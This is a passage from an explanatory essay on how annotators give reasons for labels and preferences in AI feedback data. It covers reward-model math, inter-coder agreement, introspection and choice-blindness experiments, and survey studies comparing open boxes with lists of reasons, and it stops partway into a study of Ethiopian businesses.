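# How Offered Answers and Participant Setting Affect the Reasons People Give, and What This Means for Human Feedback Data

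## What is a human rationale, and what makes one good?

A rationale is a reason that a person gives for a label, an answer or a preference. AI developers pay people, called annotators, to make large numbers of these judgements, such as marking a comment as abusive or harmless, or picking the better of two chatbot replies. Many projects also ask annotators why they chose as they did. Survey researchers have a similar but older practice, which *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) traces to 1966. Schuman proposed that year that a random part of a survey's sample be asked follow-up questions, now called probes, to learn how people had understood the survey questions. An open probe has an empty text box, while a closed probe has a list of replies to choose from.

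*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that AI researchers use them as extra training material, as examples for machines that must explain their own outputs, and as a standard for judging those machine explanations. All of these uses depend on the rationales being good, which can mean more than one thing. A rationale is interpretable if a reader can tell what specific reason it gives. It is faithful if it names what actually produced the choice. "The other answer had a factual error" is interpretable, but it is unfaithful if the writer noticed the error only after choosing.

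### Three forms

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort rationales into highlights, free text and structured explanations. One of their examples comes from natural language inference, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the first sentence a white race dog runs on a track, in the second the dog runs around his yard, and the pair is labeled a contradiction.

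A highlight marks part of the input; here an annotator might mark "track" and "yard". A free-text rationale is in the annotator's own words, in this case "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A structured rationale follows a set pattern, often a chain of short facts. An invented one for the dog is "The dog is on a race track. Race tracks belong to sports grounds. A yard belongs to a house. Therefore the dog is not in his yard."

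Highlights are quick to collect and easy to compare, but they leave out a lot. An annotator who decides that a comment contains no personal attack has nothing to mark. Identical highlights can also hide different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), a study of explanations in language inference, two annotators both marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One meant that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other meant that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Free-text explanations show this difference, but they are inconsistent and take a lot of reading. Structured explanations are a compromise between highlights and free text. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to run a pilot first and impose a pattern only where people's explanations already follow one.

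### From a comparison to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

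Many records of this kind make up preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

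$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose an untrained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.7. The difference is −0.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice, Ramaphosa, a probability of only 0.38. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. If the scores move to 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the probability rises to 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly.

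The formula has no term for the annotator's reason. An annotator who picked the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct and one who picked it because it was longer contribute the same record, and a reward model could fit that record by favouring either property. The formula also uses one scoring function for all annotators, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises as a strong assumption because their preferences differ.

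In language inference, one label usually covers more than one kind of reason. *LiTEx* took 1,002 sentence pairs, each with a single label and three written explanations, and sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, missing information or knowledge of social customs. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one kind. People can also give the same kind of reason for different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found annotators who both reasoned that the first sentence did not mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. Annotators also had strong personal habits. In one dataset, an annotator appealed to customs and typical causes in 54% of explanations, while another who had labelled largely the same items did so in 16%. A rationale therefore carries some information about its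 writer as well as about the item.

### What "good" can mean, and how to measure it

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve desirable qualities, from grammar to arithmetic accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people ranked explanations on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy and consistency. Both papers deal with explanations written by models. When a person explains their own choice, it is enough to ask whether the rationale is interpretable, specific, complete, faithful, and useful to whoever receives it.

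**Interpretable.** The usual measure is the share of replies that coders cannot interpret. Hadler's rules are a good working definition. A reply fails if the box is empty or holds random characters, if the respondent refuses, writes "don't know", only repeats the original answer or strays off topic, or if the text is too vague to fit any category ("I thought of all aspects of my life"). The share depends on the coding rules. Dewitt, Liefgreen and colleagues (2025), in *'Please explain your response'*, put 39.7% of the replies in one of their studies under "unclassified/other", but that category also includes clear replies that happen to be unique, so the figure does not measure how many replies were uninterpretable. Coders who read replies one at a time can also miss failures. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is given as the explanation for 529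 different questions in one dataset, probably by a single annotator.

**A good rationale is specific and complete.** "It was more accurate" is less specific than "it named the right president". Coders can record the difference by nesting narrow categories inside broad ones. To measure completeness, researchers generally count themes, the distinct reasons in a reply. This is a rough measure because respondents can pad their lists, and a short reply is weak evidence that someone had few reasons. Dewitt and colleagues point out that people probably did have the reasons they mention, but may have left out others that seemed too obvious to write down.

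Both counts rest on human judgement, so a second person codes the same replies independently and the researchers report how well the two agree. Raw percentages flatter the coders, since two people who assigned categories at random would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates $P_e$ by multiplying the rates at which the two coders use each category and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

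Figures from Dewitt and colleagues show why correcting for chance matters, because two codes with different raw agreement were about equally reliable after the correction. The coders agreed for 99.7% of replies on whether to apply a rare code, which fitted 2.5% of participants. If both coders used it at that rate, chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement, so kappa is about 0.94. For the common "unclassified/other" code, they agreed for 97.5% of replies, but chance would produce only 52% agreement, so kappa is about 0.95.

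Hadler's coders reached kappa values between 0.86 and 0.95 when they separated interpretable replies from the rest. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that relies on the scale, describes its boundaries as arbitrary. Kappa also assumes that each reply belongs in only one category, so a rationale with two themes violates that assumption. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe a common remedy, which is to calculate $P_o$ and $P_e$ for each theme, average each across themes, and put the averages into the formula. In any version, a high kappa means that two people read the text in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the text is true.

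Coders cannot tell from the wording whether a rationale is **faithful**. In experiments on choice blindness, some people fluently explain a choice they never made. Researchers can instead compare a person's account with many of that person's choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between options that varied on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A similar comparison in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, on how parents choose schools, gave an average of only 0.39. People's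 insight into their choices thus seems to vary considerably with the subject. The method also requires known attributes and many choices per person, so it cannot be applied to one sentence about one pair of chatbot replies.

Whether a rationale is **useful** depends on who receives it. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people a question, showed them a rationale and asked again. A rationale counted as useful if the person's answer changed from wrong to right, and as not useful if the final answer was wrong. If the person was right both times, the result was "unsure". On one set of yes-or-no questions, about 18% of rationales from the language models of the time were useful and 35% were not. The test requires a question with a known correct answer, which many preference comparisons lack.

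*Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) measured models' accuracy with and without human explanations in the input. One dataset had a poor reputation among human judges, but its explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 88% for a model trained with them. They lowered accuracy for a model that had not been trained with them. On a better-regarded dataset, the accuracy of the model trained with explanations rose from 57% to 99%. Gains this large are suspect because people wrote the explanations for answers already marked as correct, and an explanation that reveals the answer would help just as much as one that gives a reason.

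### Five rationales for one choice

The South African example can show how these measures give different results. A hypothetical annotator who knows nothing about South African politics prefers the Ramaphosa answer because it is longer and because its advice to check recent sources makes it sound careful. A hypothetical reader who believes that Zuma is still president must say which answer is right, before and after seeing the rationale. The table codes five invented rationales for the annotator's choice.

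| Rationale | Interpretable | Specific | Themes | Faithful and complete | Reader afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just better." | No | No | 0 | Cannot tell | Still wrong |
| "It felt more trustworthy." | Coders disagree | No | 0 or 1 | Partly faithful, omits length | Still wrong |
| "It was longer, and the advice to check made it sound careful." | Yes | Yes | 2 | Both | Still wrong |
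| "It was long, polite, well spelled and easy to read." | Yes | Partly | 4 | One true reason in four | Still wrong |
| "Zuma resigned in 2018 and Ramaphosa took over." | Yes | Yes | 1 | Neither | Now right |

The annotator looked up Zuma's resignation after choosing, so the sentence gives a false reason for the choice, though what it says about South Africa is true. It is also the only one of the five that helps the reader. A developer would take it as a sign that this annotator rewards accuracy, but given another pair, the annotator would again pick the long, careful-sounding answer, whether or not it was correct.

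The rationale with the most themes is mostly padding. The two coders agree on whether four of the five rationales are interpretable, and they disagree on the other because only one of them accepts "trustworthy" as a reason. Agreement expected by chance is 56%, so kappa is 0.55, but five cases are too few for a reliable kappa. The faithfulness column can be filled in only because the example stipulates the annotator's motives. In real preference data it would usually be blank.

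### What the question asks for

All five rationales are possible replies to "Why did you prefer this answer?", and some of their variety comes from the question. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that the general form, "why is [input] assigned [label]", is too open to produce useful explanations. Researchers therefore ask narrower questions, and the answers they collect differ depending on the question. For film reviews, one team asked annotators to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see the film. Another asked for all the words that reflected the reviewer's sentiment. If a review praises the acting at length and mentions a dull plot, the first request calls for only the most persuasive praise, while the second calls for all of the praise and the complaint about the plot.

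Tan also distinguishes three kinds of explanation by their content. Some describe a mechanism, meaning how the input leads to the label. For example, "it" refers to the album and the date belongs to "released", so the album came out in 1997. Others only point to evidence, as a highlight does, without showing how it supports the label. A third kind gives a procedure that anyone could apply, such as checking whether "and his wife" appears between two names. Mechanisms are closest to what people ordinarily mean by an explanation, and they are the hardest to get. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. Even people who understand a mechanism leave out most of the steps. Tan concludes that researchers should not treat human explanations as ground truth by default, though incomplete ones can still be valuable.

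The same applies to preferences. "What was wrong with the other answer?" would draw attention to Zuma, and "What did you like about this one?" to the careful tone. Two projects could publish "rationales" for the same choices that answer different questions, which is a good reason to follow Wiegreffe and Marasović's advice to publish the instructions word for word. They also recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person. Someone who explains a stranger's label can offer a plausible reason but has no access to what produced the label.

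### Design choices beyond the wording

Once a project has chosen its question, it must decide what to show beside it. It may show candidate explanations, which are possible reasons, such as "more accurate" or "easier to read", that the annotator can select, adapt or reject. It may also show alternative answers, which are the other replies the annotator could have given to the main question, such as "Jacob Zuma" in the South African case. Annotators must see both responses to compare them, but an interface can remove the rejected response before asking for a reason.

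Participant setting is where and how a person takes part, such as in a laboratory with a supervisor nearby, or at home on a phone with the television on, perhaps after fifty similar tasks. In any setting, a project can use forced answers, which respondents must give before continuing. It can force the choice, the reason, both or neither. Real projects vary several of these features at once. If an optional text box in a laboratory yields better reasons than a compulsory list on a phone, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the list, the phone or the compulsion made the difference.

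## Do people know why they chose, and does asking change the choice?

Asking annotators for their reasons assumes that they know them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their account, people asked "Why did you choose that?" work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an onlooker could, rather than recalling what caused it. They answer fluently, and they are right when the plausible cause is the real one.

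### The stockings experiment

The best-known evidence comes from a study by Nisbett and Wilson, presented as a consumer survey in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people held off choosing the items they saw first because they were used to shopping around.

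An annotator comparing two chatbot responses sees a similar display, with one response on the left and one on the right. A project can randomise the sides so that any preference for one side cancels out over many comparisons. But if the side influenced a particular choice, the annotator would probably give some other reason for it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Across eight such tests, the memorised pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said "Tide", students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recite them. Some of these reasons may have been true. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those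 who gave it did not need the word pairs, though nobody can tell which students those were.

People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, but this made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it predicted much the same effect. Those who had read the description judged its influence no more accurately than those who had only imagined reading it, as one would expect if both groups were relying on a general theory of what makes a scene moving.

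### When people can report their reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on what the person was attending to at the time. People can report information that passed through their short-term memory, especially if they say it aloud while they are still thinking about it. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports in earlier research, and they counted motives and reasons among the things people often cannot retrieve directly.

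They also suggested a way to tell stronger reports from weaker ones. If a researcher asks people whether they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals, a "yes" is weak evidence because people can say it without remembering anything. An answer that immediately names particular goals, and fits the other evidence of how the person reached the solution, is much harder to explain without memory. By the same standard, an annotator who cites a specific wrong date in the rejected response gives better evidence than one who writes "accuracy". The date shows that the annotator noticed the error, though the error may not have affected the choice.

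Long sessions make reports worse. After many similar trials, people remember little about any one of them, and the repeated steps become automatic, which leaves less to report. If the researcher asks "How did you do these tasks?", participants must piece together a general account from what they recall. Someone who has just compared fifty pairs of responses is in the same position, which is one reason to ask about each choice soon after it.

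The two sides disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it was both noticeable and plausible. In the South African example, the wrong president's name is both, so an annotator who rejected the Zuma answer for that reason could probably say so. An annotator influenced by the answer's position on the screen would be less likely to report it, because position is neither noticeable nor plausible as a reason.

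Adair and Spinner (1981) also criticized the 1977 evidence itself. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, they concluded that the review of earlier research was selective and that the new experiments were open to demand characteristics, which are cues about what a researcher expects or would find sensible. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants who named another cause might often have been right that it mattered more. They had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. When Morris, Carlson and colleagues compared reported weights with fitted ones, they found that people choosing rental homes were right about a great deal.

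*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers of the stockings experiment confuse the decision process with the causes of that process. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and chose the one that felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it feel smoother. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it gives less reason to rely on rationales. The shopper's report that "it felt smoothest" would be honest, and it would still mislead a shopkeeper deciding which stockings to stock.

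### Choice blindness

The stockings experiment shows that position affected shoppers' choices as a group, but it cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues addressed this problem in 2005 by asking participants to choose between two faces and secretly swapping the faces on some trials, so that people had to explain why they had chosen a face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, many gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had never made. Researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

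People notice more reversals when the subject matters to them. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, participants detected between a third and a half of the reversals. Measurements of pupil size suggest that some participants may also notice reversals they don't report. A false choice can also have lasting effects. Wu cites a study in which manipulated preferences for faces carried over into later choices, and Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that political attitudes can shift in the same way.

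### Swapped chatbot responses

Wu adapted the method to AI feedback. Fifty people on the recruitment site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and required a written justification. On four of these ten pages, it showed the response the participant had just rejected. No label revealed the swap, so participants could notice it only by remembering what they had read.

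Participants reported the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%). Raters then compared every justification with both responses to see which one it described.

| The justification... | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that were only in the original |
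| fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped response had one |
| fitted neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and repeated its claim about the brightest object in the sky.

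People look less gullible in the table than the headline figure of 91% undetected suggests. Raters could trace the justification to one of the two responses in 111 of the undetected trials, and in 62% of those it was the response the participant had originally chosen. These participants were apparently writing from memory and paying little attention to the page. Even so, the details they mentioned may not have decided their choice.

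Even the 42 justifications that fitted the swapped response are ambiguous, because the page presented a response and asked what was good about it, and some participants may simply have answered that question. The vague replies are even harder to interpret. Wu sorted only the swapped trials this way, so we do not know whether people were any less vague about their real choices.

Some participants may also have noticed a swap without reporting it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly said that this was not the chosen response. Criticising the response was not enough. Eleven people reported at least one swap, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have noticed at the time and carried on, or realised only later.

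There are several reasons not to apply the 9% to annotation in general:

- The sample was small. Wu's margin of error (86% to 94% undetected) treats the 200 trials as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is larger.
- The text was unfamiliar and the choices were probably often close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and someone who barely prefers one response has little reason to notice when the other appears.
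- The justification page showed one response. Professional annotation platforms often keep both on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to catch.
- Language models did the initial coding. Wu checked it by hand, but a second review by further models still moved 13 justifications to a different category.

Wu's human experiment shows that a fluent, relevant justification is poor evidence that the writer chose the response it describes. Wu also takes the results as evidence that preferences form partly while people are stating them, which goes further than the experiment supports. Participants made their choices before the swap, so an ordinary project would have recorded those choices correctly, and Wu did not measure how many people would have changed their minds if asked to compare the same pair again. Wu goes on to test how swapped labels affect reward models.

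### Does giving a reason change the judgement?

In Wu's experiment, people chose before they explained. Many projects ask for the choice and the reason together, and annotators who know they will have to give a reason might choose differently.

Analysing why you like something can change how you rate it. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. A common explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their opinion to fit. Disagreeing with experts doesn't necessarily mean the students were wrong about what they liked, but *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*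 (Blumenau, 2025) cites this study alongside others in which thinking about reasons affected people's decisions and how satisfied they were afterwards.

**Giving reasons can also improve judgements.** In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only rated the page on a four-point scale, while others also had to copy and paste two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Both versions paid five cents. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared their ratings with official ones made for a search-engine evaluation.

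| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers calculated accuracy only from whether workers judged a page relevant or not. They ignored the content of the excerpts, so the improvement came from requiring workers to provide them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to justify a rating makes workers think harder and removes the reward for cheating, since finding a plausible excerpt for a random rating takes about as much work as doing the task honestly. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

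The extra two seconds apply only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These workers were 8% of the workforce but did about half of the work, and they took longer to reach full speed when they had to supply excerpts. In an earlier project, three trusted annotators took twice as long on film reviews when they also highlighted phrases as rationales.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Officially, 54% of the pages were rated relevant, so chance agreement with those ratings cannot exceed 54%. An accuracy of 80% across all the pages should then give a kappa of at least 0.57, but McDonnell and colleagues report 0.51. Every measure improved with excerpts, so I am fairly confident in the direction of the result, but I would not rely on its exact size.

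*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) is a longer analysis of the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication. The researchers checked whether the excerpt version had attracted more experienced workers. Data loss left only 43% of the judgements usable, but in those, accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among experienced workers and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the rest. Experience therefore does not explain the gain. Self-selection might still explain it, because workers chose their own tasks and careless workers may have avoided the version that required more effort.

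Excerpts suited judgements of relevance better than judgements of irrelevance, because one passage can prove that a page is relevant but can't rule out relevant material elsewhere on the page. Some workers who judged a page irrelevant pasted a sentence summing up what it was about, and others wrote "N/A". Requiring excerpts only for relevant pages would avoid this problem but give workers a reason to call pages irrelevant, since that would be less work.

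McDonnell and colleagues also showed one worker's rating and excerpt to a second worker, who could confirm or change the rating. The initial ratings were wrong for 22% of pages. Reviewers corrected most of these, leaving 4% wrong, and introduced no new errors. The excerpts may have helped as rationales, but no group of reviewers saw the ratings without them, so a second look alone may explain much of the improvement.

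**Giving reasons sometimes changes people's choices very little.** Blumenau asked people in the UK about six political issues, including the minimum wage, the top rate of income tax and offensive speech, with each person answering on four. Half just picked one of five policies. The other half first had to think carefully about their position and write down as many reasons for it as possible. The survey had 3,010 respondents in January 2022. A few months later, 2,545 of them took part again, along with 1,438 new people.

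If people build their opinions out of whatever reasons come to mind, then bringing more reasons to mind should make those opinions more stable, more consistent across issues and perhaps less polarised. If the opinion comes first and the reasons only defend it, writing them down should change little. Blumenau's results fit the second account better:

- **Stability.** The correlation between a person's answers in the two surveys was only 0.007 higher among those who gave reasons, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.049.
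- **Consistency.** Correlations between views on different issues rose by 0.086 in the original sample, and by 0.100 when the same people returned. Among the new respondents the increase was 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- **Polarisation.** Average disagreement hardly changed in any of the three comparisons. Nor did opinion shift to the left or right on average.

Respondents did the exercise. The typical respondent who had to give reasons spent 69 seconds on the page before choosing a policy, compared with 6 seconds for the others, and wrote roughly 15 to 22 words. However, the results all describe groups. If writing reasons moved some people to the left and as many to the right, and did so again in the second survey, the average position and the stability score could both stay the same. Blumenau also did not measure how strongly people held their views, which might change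 if reasons mainly serve to defend an opinion.

### Why the results differ

Ericsson and Simon, writing about people who think aloud, held that putting thoughts into words changes the thinking only if the instructions call for information that the person would not otherwise have attended to. A worker asked for an excerpt from a web page has to read what they would otherwise have skimmed, and the extra reading turns up evidence about the right answer. Someone asked why they like a jam has to find words for a liking that never depended on words, and the features that come to mind may have little to do with enjoyment. Someone with a settled view on the minimum wage may just write out familiar arguments for that view. Blumenau suggests that strong initial feelings about politics may bias any reasoning that follows, and that people may know too little about political issues to reason well about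 them.

The studies differ in other ways that matter. Researchers could check relevance judgements against official answers and see that they improved, but there was no correct answer for a respondent's views on income tax. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per page, which gave them an incentive to rush and left plenty of room for improvement. Their excerpts also had to come from the page, whereas people giving reasons in their own words can draw on anything, including stock explanations that sound like good reasons.

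Comparisons of chatbot responses include both kinds of judgement. When one response contains an error, having to quote the sentence that decided the choice would probably make annotators read more closely, although it would not supply facts they don't know. When the choice is between two poems or two messages of sympathy, the same requirement could push annotators towards the response whose merits are easier to state, such as more detail or a clear structure. None of these experiments tested that. If both effects are real, a project that measured only its average accuracy on factual questions would detect the benefit but not the harm to the other kind of judgement.

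## What happens when people are offered possible reasons?

A project that wants reasons from thousands of annotators can give them an empty text box or a list of candidate explanations. A list is cheaper and faster because nobody has to read and code the replies. *Toward Scalable Research* (2025) describes an urgent need for methods that keep pace with AI development, and compares a structured and an unstructured way of probing what nurses understood about an AI-infused display of patient data.

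### How a list changes the task

Survey researchers often divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the reply format. A list of possible reasons can affect all four. Suppose the annotator who preferred the Ramaphosa answer sees "Why did you prefer this answer?" above the options "more accurate", "more up to date", "easier to read", "more polite" and "more cautious".

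1. **Understanding.** With only an empty box, the annotator might write "I follow South African politics", which is a sensible reply to a different question. The list makes it clear that the project wants to know about the response.
2. **Retrieving.** "More cautious" may remind the annotator of the advice to check recent sources, which did affect the choice but had slipped their mind.
3. **Judging.** The annotator may tick "more up to date" because it is true of the response, even though they never thought about it while choosing.
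4. **Replying.** Ticking is less work than typing, so the annotator may report a reason they would not have bothered to write down.

Offering annotators a list of possible reasons improves the record when it clarifies the question, jogs their memory or saves them effort, but makes it worse when it suggests a reason they never had. Nobody can tell which of these happened just from seeing that an annotator ticked a reason.

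### Hadler's experiment

In late 2020, Hadler asked 2,184 members of a German online panel how satisfied they were with their life and with their relationship, and how good their health was. For each question, a probe repeated the person's answer and asked which aspects of their life, relationship or health they had considered. Some respondents got an empty text box. Others got a list of aspects in random order, with an "other" box at the bottom, and could tick as many as they liked.

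Hadler also varied when the probes appeared, and randomly assigned each person to a format and timing. Some people saw each probe on the page right after its question. The rest saw the probes only after answering all three questions and ten more on unrelated topics, such as fare evasion.

| | Box, at once | Box, later | List, at once | List, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uninterpretable replies** | | | | |
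| Life satisfaction | 20% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Relationship | 31% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| Health | 28% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| **Average themes per interpretable reply** | | | | |
| Life satisfaction | 2.50 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Relationship | 1.60 | 1.52 | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| Health | 1.43 | 1.46 | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| **Aspects named for life satisfaction** | | | | |
| "Relationship" | 16% | 26% | 49% | 48% |
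| "Health" | 41% | 38% | 64% | 58% |

The lists produced far fewer uninterpretable replies. They also produced more themes for relationships and health, but not clearly more for life satisfaction, perhaps because most people can name several parts of their life without help. When both measures are combined, 100 people asked at once about their health would give about 103 themes through the box and 240 through the list.

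People with a list took longer to start because they had more to read, but they finished sooner. Hadler's average times for an immediate reply about life satisfaction add up to about 31 seconds with the box and 19 with the list. For the other two topics, the list saved only four or five seconds. People also tried to leave at least one box blank more often than at least one list (5% compared with 1%).

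**Delay harmed the replies less than format did.** In both formats, people who got the probes later took roughly one to three seconds longer to start replying. The delay clearly increased uninterpretable replies only for life satisfaction, and it had no detectable effect on the number of themes.

Delay also changed what some people wrote. The late group answered a question about their relationship before explaining their life satisfaction, and 26% of those given a text box mentioned the relationship, compared with 16% of those asked immediately. Hadler interprets this as people filling a gap in memory with something they had seen since. The list groups showed no such change, presumably because their list included "relationship" whenever they were asked. The effect did not appear for health, although the late group had also answered a question about that, so people may borrow reasons from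 intervening questions but do not always do so.

An annotator who explains five comparisons at the end of a batch could make the same mistake. If the last pair differed mainly in formatting, the annotator might give "better formatted" as the reason for an earlier choice that had nothing to do with formatting. This is another argument for asking about each choice straight away.

### A ticked box is interpretable almost by construction

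The two formats faced very different tests, so the gap between 20–31% and 2% is not good evidence of a large improvement in quality. A written reply could fail in many ways, including by being too vague, while a reply to the list failed only if the person ticked nothing, or ticked only "other" and then wrote something uninterpretable. Anyone who ticked listed reasons at random would have passed.

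The written reply "all aspects of my life" was too vague to count. Someone with the same thought who was given the list could have ticked every box, and each tick would have counted as a theme. Their reply would have been easier to code, even though their thinking was no more definite.

The format also changes who is included in the theme counts. Hadler counted themes only in interpretable replies, so the box averages leave out up to about a third of respondents, while the list averages include nearly everyone. If the people left out were also the least thoughtful, the comparison somewhat favors the box.

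The wording of the probe limits what we can conclude about preferences from the results. Hadler asked what people had considered, which is easier to turn into a list than why they gave their answer. Neuert and Lenzner (2023), in *Design of multiple open-ended probes in cognitive online pretests using web probing*, treat "Why did you choose this answer?" as a separate kind of probe. An annotator who considered accuracy, politeness and length but based the decision on accuracy alone could correctly tick all three in response to Hadler's question, but those ticks would not show why the annotator made that choice.

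### Where do the extra reasons come from?

Of the people given a list, 49% ticked their relationship as something they had considered, while only 16% of those without a list wrote it. Some of the difference probably comes from people who had thought about their partner but didn't type it. Others may have seen the word on the list and agreed that a relationship is obviously part of a life. The true figure could well be somewhere in between, but Hadler's data don't show where.

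Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser made the best-known comparisons of open and closed questions. In one, described in *other problems with polls*, a page on an introductory psychology website, they asked people what was most important for children to prepare them for life. Of the people who saw "To think for themselves" on a list, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% of those who had to come up with their own answer gave it. That answer is easy to agree with but does not readily come to mind. Some people may also have written something close to it, such as "independence", which coders could have put in a different category.

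Effortmark's *Book review* quotes Schuman and Presser as saying that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". They also warned that the wording of an open question can restrict answers without anyone noticing, and they saw no way to discover this except by systematically comparing open and closed versions.

#### Why Ethiopian businesses did not advertise

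*Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons for Their Behavior* (Lau and McHenry, 2014) compared formats for questions about reasons, which are closer to annotators' work than Schuman and Presser's question about values. Interviewers visited 608 owners and managers of small and medium businesses in Addis Ababa and asked why they did not advertise, switch suppliers or share storage with another business.

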